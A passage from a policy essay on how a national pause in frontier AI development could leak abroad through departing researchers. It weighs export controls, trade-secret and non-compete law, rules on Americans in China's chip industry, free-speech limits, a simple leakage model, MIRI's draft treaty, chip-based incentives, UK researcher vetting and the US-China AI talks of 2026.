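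The November 2026 rule on remote access removed the export-control category for model weights, which Morrison Foerster identifies as 4E091, without replacing it. A pause law would need a new control on weights, without easy approval for exports to friendly countries that had not paused.

### Trade secrets and non-compete agreements

Departing researchers are more likely to break the law on trade secrets. The two main American offences are theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison for each count, and economic espionage, which carries up to 15. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

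The difference between the two offences decided much of the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who worked at Google from 2019 to 2023. Ding took thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and founded a company in China while still employed there. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but left the theft counts in place. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

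That penalty would hardly deter someone whose new employer was offering millions of dollars. The case also took two and a half years from the first indictment to the sentence, and a pause might be over by then. If Ding had joined a private laboratory in Toronto, prosecutors would have had even less reason to allege espionage. An espionage charge might be more likely to succeed against someone who took secrets to a laboratory owned by a Gulf state.

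The evidence against Ding consisted of documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. If this was true, what he remembered may have been as valuable as what he copied, but the charges concerned the copied documents.

A more basic problem with using trade-secret law to enforce a pause is that the secret belongs to the company, which can share it with anyone it likes. A paused American developer could license its training methods to a partner in Singapore without breaking trade-secret law.

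California law has also made non-compete agreements void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business, and since 2024 this has applied even to agreements signed in other states. An engineer can therefore resign from Anthropic and join a competitor immediately. Secrecy agreements remain valid, but a federal judge hearing a trade-secret case may not block someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know. English courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete, often for up to a year, so a researcher leaving a London laboratory might have to wait longer to join a competitor than one leaving a laboratory in San Francisco.

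Congress could override California's rule for frontier researchers during a pause. This would help only if employers went to court, and a company that opposed the pause might be happy for its former staff to continue the work abroad.

### Americans in China's chip industry

The best evidence about limits on whom people may work for comes from October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) describes how the new rule restricted the activities of "US persons" as well as goods. US persons are American citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. From 12 October, they needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at Chinese factories that made advanced ones,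 even if the equipment and materials had no connection with the United States. Wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison.

Gordon (2022) estimated in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives. Evertiq reports an estimate of 43 Americans in top management at 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies. Many had trained and worked in the United States before going to China, so they were the kind of people a foreign AI lab would most like to hire.

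Employers reacted within days:

- Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large Chinese maker of memory chips, asked employees with American citizenship or green cards to leave, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*.
- Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, and the Dutch company ASML suspended their American employees, according to Mezha.
- Americans at YMTC, ChangXin Memory and at least two other Chinese chip organisations reportedly resigned one after another, some of them from senior posts. Semiconductor Digest published this account, by the research firm IDTechEx.

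No reliable count exists of the people who stopped. Much of the reporting relied on unnamed insiders, and Sixth Tone quotes an executive who said only that key experts at three companies "may have to leave". The US government also let some Americans continue, and in 2023 it exempted people working for companies based in the United States or allied countries.

Even less is known about how many people kept their jobs by giving up their citizenship. TechSpot mentions reports of this but names nobody. RSIS (2022), a Singaporean school of international studies, wrote in November that it was not yet clear what the founders of two Chinese equipment makers, AMEC and ACM Research, would do. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, stayed. Earlier reports had listed him as American, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen.

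Skilled people therefore seem to comply quickly with such a rule if their employers enforce it. Companies that depended on American equipment removed engineers in Wuhan before the American government had to find them. Foreign AI laboratories similarly depend on American chips, and might dismiss their American staff rather than risk losing their chip supply.

Complying with the 2022 rule was easier than complying with a pause would be. An engineer who left YMTC could do similar work in Arizona, Taiwan or South Korea, while a frontier researcher who obeyed a pause would have to give up frontier research. The rule also did not stop the Chinese companies from continuing with their Chinese staff.

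### How the rule could apply to frontier AI

A version for AI could require US persons to get a licence before helping to train models above a certain size in any country without an equivalent pause. Because of the size limit, the rule would not cover an American who builds a chatbot for a bank in Madrid. Congress would have to decide whether helping includes giving advice, managing a team or investing money, and whether an American could do safety research at a laboratory that was also training larger models. If the law allowed that, the laboratory might describe much of its other research as safety work.

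The Commerce Department probably could not write this rule by itself. The law lets it regulate what Americans do abroad only in connection with a short list of dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. The department justified the 2022 rule by citing the military uses of advanced chips. It could make a similar argument about a laboratory in Beijing, but could hardly do so about one in Toronto.

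The Atomic Energy Act is a closer model. It forbids Americans to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing nuclear material abroad unless the Secretary of Energy has authorised the work. Officials have approved work in many friendly countries in advance and require individual permission for work in the others. During an AI pause, Congress could give the same advance approval for work in countries that had also paused.

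However it was worded, the rule would not cover most of the people likely to leave. In the earlier forecast based on tax studies, nearly all of the researchers the country lost were foreign nationals. A Chinese or Indian engineer without a green card stops being a US person on leaving the country, and one with a green card can give it up. Americans can renounce their citizenship, but they need another one to avoid becoming stateless. The United States also taxes wealthy people who renounce as if they had sold everything they own, which could mean a very large bill for a researcher with valuable shares in an AI company.

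### China's rule on posted staff

China instead regulates what companies do with their employees. State Council Order No. 837, a cabinet regulation on investment abroad, took effect on 1 July 2026, about two months after Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* explains that investors may not use a foreign investment to transfer technology that China bans from export, and that they need permission to transfer technology whose export it restricts. According to the law firm Han Kun, the forms of transfer covered include sending technicians abroad, arranging for people to work in another country, giving technical guidance across borders and training people abroad.

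Chinese law already controlled technology exports, but according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*, it had not explicitly connected those controls with investment abroad. If a Chinese company opened a laboratory in Singapore and sent engineers to teach the local staff a restricted method, officials could now treat the lessons as an illegal transfer even if the company sent no files abroad. Pillsbury says the penalties under the order include fines, forced sale of the investment and limits on future investment abroad.

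The order has two large gaps. First, it applies to investors, so it doesn't seem to cover an engineer who resigns and takes a job in Singapore without a Chinese company's help, though an exit ban could stop that engineer. Second, it depends on China's list of controlled technologies, which did not include language models or agents when officials reviewed the Manus deal. Unless China has added them since, a company could argue that the order does not apply to most of what its AI engineers know.

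An American pause could use a similar rule against the least visible kind of leakage, in which companies move work abroad without their staff emigrating. Under such a rule, Google could not send its Californian researchers to London for six months or have them guide a training run there by video call. It would be fairly easy to hold the company responsible, because travel bookings, calendars and payroll records would show what its staff had been doing.

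### Free speech and secret research

Rules on sharing know-how must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects scientific discussion. The best-known precedent is the lawsuit of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley in the 1990s. The State Department refused him permission to publish the program or a paper explaining it. A district court ruled that both were protected speech (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). An appeals court agreed about the source code, the human-readable form of the program. But it then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing.

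The opinion is therefore not binding, though other courts have followed its reasoning. In 2000, an appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected as speech. In 2001, another court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech, because they are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and that even an expert can't read. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not weights. According to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), the question was still open in October 2026. If Rozenshtein is right, a government could control weights much more easily than explanations of how to produce them. That is a problem for a pause,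 because researchers who emigrate take this knowledge with them.

Congress could try to make AI know-how itself secret, as it did with nuclear weapons. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person with no government contract. If the same rule covered methods of training frontier models, the government would control those methods, and a company could not give them away even if it wanted to.

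Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. But they expect courts to treat such a system as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. To defend it, the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think commercial research may get weaker protection than academic research, which would make the system easier to defend, since companies do most frontier work. Mark (2025) presents this analysis as a starting point in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*.

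The government has gone to court to enforce the nuclear rule against the press only once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the writer had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Much of what a new AI laboratory needs is already in public papers or in models with published weights, and classification can't make it secret again.

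Most people who knew how to build an atomic bomb in 1946 had worked under military secrecy, but the people who know how to train frontier AI models work for private companies, and many are foreign nationals. The United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens, so unless Congress made an exception, classifying their knowledge would bar many of them from working in their field and give them a reason to leave.

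A ban on working for particular foreign laboratories has a better chance in court than a ban on publishing. In 2010, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to foreign groups that the government lists as terrorist, even for peaceful activities. The Court stressed that people could still say what they liked independently of those groups. A judge might defer less to the government if the foreign group were a legitimate company in London, but the distinction between speaking in public and working for someone would still help the government's case.

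### What the authorities could prove

Courts let people keep using the general skills they gained at a previous job, but in AI these skills are very hard to separate from trade secrets. Suppose an engineer learns at a frontier laboratory that large training runs become unstable when a certain setting is too high, then chooses a lower setting at the next laboratory. The first company could claim that the engineer stole a trade secret, while the engineer could argue that the choice came from general experience.

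Very valuable facts of this sort can be short enough to pass on in one sentence. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. A colleague who knew the right answer could have corrected them in one conversation. AI laboratories also spend much of their computing power on experiments that fail, so a recruit who warns against an experiment that has already failed elsewhere could save a laboratory with few chips months of work.

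No inspector would hear that conversation, but a job at a foreign laboratory is much easier to detect, because laboratories announce senior recruits, colleagues talk, and Americans abroad have to file US tax returns. A rule about whom people work for is therefore easier to enforce than a rule about what they say.

Punishing someone who ignored the rule would still be difficult while they stayed abroad. Countries generally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries, and training a large model would be legal in a country without a pause. The United States could seize any property the researcher had there and arrest them if they visited. It could also impose sanctions, as the State Department did in October 2026 against Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Many people would hesitate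 to take a job that meant they couldn't visit their parents in the United States without risking arrest, but someone without close ties to the country might not.

### An engineer who takes no files

Suppose an American engineer resigns from a paused laboratory in San Francisco and joins a private one in London, where there is no pause. The engineer takes no documents, code or weights. The pause law bans only the training of larger models in the United States.

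| What the engineer does | Under present American law | What a new rule would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the job | Lawful, and California would not enforce a non-compete | Working for a frontier developer in a country without a pause |
| Uses published methods | Lawful | Nothing specific, since a ban on using or discussing them would probably fail in court |
| Diagnoses a failing training run from experience | Lawful | The job itself, because nobody can separate the skill from the person |
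| Repeats the old laboratory's secret methods from memory | A breach of contract and possibly a crime, but hard to prove | Unpublished training methods, through export law, so that the government need not wait for the company to complain |
| Says which secret experiments failed | Possibly unlawful, and even harder to prove | Failed results as well as successful methods |
| Shares secrets with the old employer's permission | Generally lawful | Transfers by companies as well as by individuals |
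| Persuades former colleagues to follow | Usually lawful in California | Recruiting for such a developer |
| Leads the training of a larger model than the pause allows | Lawful | Helping to train it, wherever the American lives |

So at present, the engineer could do nearly everything the London laboratory wanted without breaking American law, and would run a small risk by revealing secrets. A rule against taking the job would change the engineer's legal position most, because they would break it just by starting work, whatever they told their new colleagues.

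If the engineer were an Indian citizen on an H-1B visa, that rule would stop applying once they left the United States. They would still have to keep their old employer's secrets, but only Britain could forbid them from training the model.

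## Agreements that close the destinations

A government that pauses AI development has limited power to keep its people and secrets at home, but other governments can give people less reason to leave. Only a few countries have enough chips for frontier work. If those countries restricted the work too, an engineer who moved to one of them would face much the same rules as at home.

If a host country only refused visas to frontier researchers, its own developers could continue their work and still get advice from abroad by video call. A limit on the work itself would cover both newcomers and local staff.

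### How leakage falls as hosts join

Suppose the home country in the earlier worked example, with 100 researchers and 72 units of compute, has three possible hosts, each with 10 researchers and 5 units. When the home country pauses, 30 of its researchers leave and spread evenly across the hosts. Whenever a host joins the pause, the emigrants there move to the hosts that are still open. The leakage rate, L, is now the rise in the open hosts divided by the fall in all the paused countries.

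| Hosts still open | Rise in open hosts | Fall in paused countries | L | Speed of each open host compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8 | 84.9 | 10.4% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 8.2 | 91.9 | 8.9% | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 7.1 | 99.0 | 7.1% | 2.0 times |
| 0 | 0 | 106.1 | 0% | – |

The first two hosts to join the agreement reduce leakage by only about a third, because the emigrants all move to the last host and double its speed. In practice, some people who would move to London would not move to Abu Dhabi. If only ten of the 30 went to the last host and the rest stayed at home, leakage (L) would be 3 per cent.

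Halving the last host's compute would also bring L down to 3 per cent, even if all 30 emigrants went there. If the host doubled its compute instead, L would rise to 13 per cent, which is higher than when all three hosts were open. An incomplete agreement therefore needs control over chips as well as many members.

China's absence from an agreement would matter most, because the country has its own chip industry and experienced developers, and many of the foreign researchers in the United States come from China and could return.

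If China joined, the most important country outside the agreement might be a large European one such as France, which needs no licence for American chips and already has an experienced developer in Mistral. The Gulf states have bigger building plans but need American licences for those chips.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for closing every destination comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. It is the full text of a possible treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The plan rests on the premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever built it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months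 before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

The United States and China would run the treaty together, and each could veto decisions. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights, and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would have no oversight. The treaty would also cap further training of existing models at 10^23 operations to stop developers from building on them.

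Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to complete a training run of the banned size. A few emigrants with a cluster of that size could therefore run small experiments but not train frontier models.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Members would ban work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient chips. They also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The list is long because a company in one country might hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would then have to stop the work.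 Nora Belrose expected researchers to work remotely without leaving home, which these rules would prohibit.

Under the draft, frontier researchers could still travel, but governments would track them. Possible measures include interviews by American and Chinese officials, records of where former frontier researchers work, and auditors inside organisations that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They cite the centre that gave grants to former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for keeping such people employed.

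The treaty would offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. It would also forbid governments to punish them by restricting their movement. China reportedly makes AI staff and their relatives ask permission to travel. That would be hard to combine with the asylum offer, since an engineer who can't leave the country can't easily claim asylum in another.

By default, members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement. Those states could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check how they used them. If a state worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and then, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Before withdrawing, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

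The threat of force might deter a small host, but it could also start a war. Belrose opposed a pause partly for fear that countries that had paused would be tempted to attack those that had not. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors could miss a small team using ordinary computers and a new approach to AI. In the United States, the ban on teaching and publishing would face the same free-speech objections as a purely American secrecy law.

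Scher and colleagues expect that nearly every country would join an agreement if the United States and China led it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, partly supports this expectation. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left. Although the world has survived those four exceptions, if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the world would not survive even one country building it outside the agreement.

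### Chips as the price of joining

David Manheim, a researcher on policy for catastrophic risks, suggested a milder condition in a 2023 online debate. As Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Manheim wanted a pause to last until governments had set up agencies to monitor frontier models. Those governments would restrict chip exports only to countries that neither cooperated with the agencies nor created their own.

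A host could accept this more easily than MIRI's treaty because the host could keep developing AI under supervision. But a government that wanted to attract emigrants could satisfy the condition with a regulator that approved everything. Exporters would have to judge how strict each regulator was, and might be reluctant to fail an ally. Alexander adds that withholding chips would slow a country like China only a little, because its own chips would eventually be good enough. Based on the production figures above, reaching that point could take years.

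The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used a similar incentive. It barred members from trading those chemicals with non-members, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. But most of the chemicals turned out to have affordable substitutes, while a country that gave up frontier AI would have nothing to replace it with.

The United States has already tried rationing chips by country. Under the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, close allies could buy freely and countries under an arms embargo could buy almost nothing. According to *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, most other trading partners could order up to 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027 without a special authorisation. That is about 4 per cent of the compute at the largest American data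 centre, so the same quota would keep a host country well below frontier scale. A government that had paused could revive the scheme and give the best terms to countries that joined the pause. When the Trump administration was about to drop the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said one possible replacement was to negotiate separate deals with individual governments, using chips as leverage.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is sceptical of such bargaining, and criticises Washington for changing its chip policy so often that allies can't plan around it. A host that expected the next president to lift the restrictions might simply wait. President Trump has objected for a different reason, warning in July 2025 that the United States must not "force our partners into a rival technology" (quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global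 Competitiveness*). Huawei makes too few chips for partners to switch soon, but their switching could become a serious problem in a ten-year pause.

### Refusing people and training

Governments have also agreed to keep dangerous knowledge from particular foreigners. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on all states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran build nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. The measure ended in January 2016 under the Iran nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered its return in September 2025, but Russia and China dispute that it is back in force.

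The Council made a similar request about North Koreans in 2009 and turned it into an obligation in March 2016. According to the United Nations, the American representative said the new sanctions went further than any others in two decades. The obligation covers teaching by states "within their territories or by their nationals", as quoted by the American Society of International Law, so a German physicist may not teach such a course in Pyongyang either. One set of implementing rules, published by Better Regulation, lists advanced computer simulation and related computer science alongside subjects such as nuclear engineering.

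The evidence that these bans worked is poor. North Korea tested its most powerful bomb in September 2017, a year and a half after the teaching ban became compulsory. It had been testing bombs since 2006, so the ban probably came too late to stop it learning the basics. Some states had also ignored the earlier request. UN monitors reported in 2016 that a space-technology centre in India had trained about 30 North Koreans since the 1990s. The Netherlands was stricter and excluded Iranians from some nuclear courses and sites, but its Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful discrimination.

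Britain vets individuals through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which many foreigners must pass before they apply for a visa to study or research sensitive subjects. The scheme began in November 2007, according to Wikipedia's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, and has covered researchers as well as students since 2021. The University of Oxford's *The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* explains that officials look for knowledge that could be used in weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons.

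Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026) reports that the UK government rejected about 3 per cent of applications in 2024 and now receives nearly 40,000 a year, which would mean roughly 1,200 refusals a year. Nobody outside government can tell whether the refusals keep weapons knowledge from anyone. Officials won't even publish the numbers for Chinese applicants, citing national security, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament. Someone refused in Britain may also learn the same things elsewhere.

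The side effects of the UK's security checks are easier to see. The Russell Group of leading British universities surveyed 1,450 students and staff and found that student applications took 53 working days on average, against a target of 30. The universities said that some excellent young scientists had gone to other countries instead, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’* (2023). The checks have since become faster. Of 33,945 applications between January and mid-November 2025, only 670 took longer than 30 working days, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025).

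A country with this system could easily vet a few thousand frontier researchers, but it would have to change whom it checks and why. ATAS exempts citizens of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and several other allies, according to Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (2022). During an American pause, these could be the people foreign laboratories most wanted to hire. Officials would also need to ask what a recruit could teach a British laboratory, whereas they now ask what applicants might learn in Britain and use elsewhere.

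### Why a host might refuse, and what could change its mind

A host that stayed open would gain experienced staff, investment and perhaps the world's leading AI company, and it would gain more as other hosts closed. In the example above, the last open host receives all 30 emigrants instead of ten, so each country that joins the agreement gives the remaining ones more reason to stay out.

A small state can't attract a frontier AI laboratory just by changing its laws, because the laboratory also needs foreign chips and a power station's worth of electricity. Small states have built whole industries by offering easier rules, but some of these, such as ship registration, need little more than an office. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register over two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage, though people elsewhere own most of the ships. Malta began licensing online casinos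 early, and gambling now makes up roughly a tenth of its economy.

Larger countries can also shut down an industry that a smaller country shelters from their laws. Switzerland's bank secrecy law dates from 1934 and helped make the country a centre for foreign money. In 2009 its largest bank, UBS, paid $780 million to settle an American tax-evasion case and agreed to hand over clients' names, because it could have lost its American business if convicted. The United States could put similar pressure on a bank that financed a frontier AI laboratory abroad. But that pressure could come late, since Swiss bank secrecy had lasted 75 years before the United States pushed that hard.

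The United States and China could press a host country much harder together than either could alone. The United States controls most of the chips and access to dollars, while China is the largest trading partner of many possible hosts. If only the United States paused, a host that lost its American chips could ask China for investment and whatever chips Huawei could spare. If both paused, the host would have no other large supplier of chips. But it could still use the machines it already had, so the pressure would work best before the host had built a large data centre.

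Close allies might be harder to deal with than small states. An American president would be reluctant to cut France off from dollars, and the European Union could retaliate by holding back ASML's chipmaking machines. But European governments would have less reason to resist if they shared the fear that led to the pause.

### The US–China talks in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their AI talks in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). The Chinese account mentions jointly preventing the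 misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

The governments then announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but this is Trump's name for AI in general, and the Chinese text refers simply to AI.

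On 19 November the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed that "minimum guardrails" were needed. They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Neither the dialogue nor the Shenzhen talks produced a published limit on AI development.

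Scher and colleagues describe one path to their proposed treaty that starts with a joint declaration, shared information and secure communication between officials. Negotiations on training limits begin only in the third stage. By December 2026, the two countries had agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents and little else from the first two stages. Their announcements did not commit any other country to restrict frontier work.
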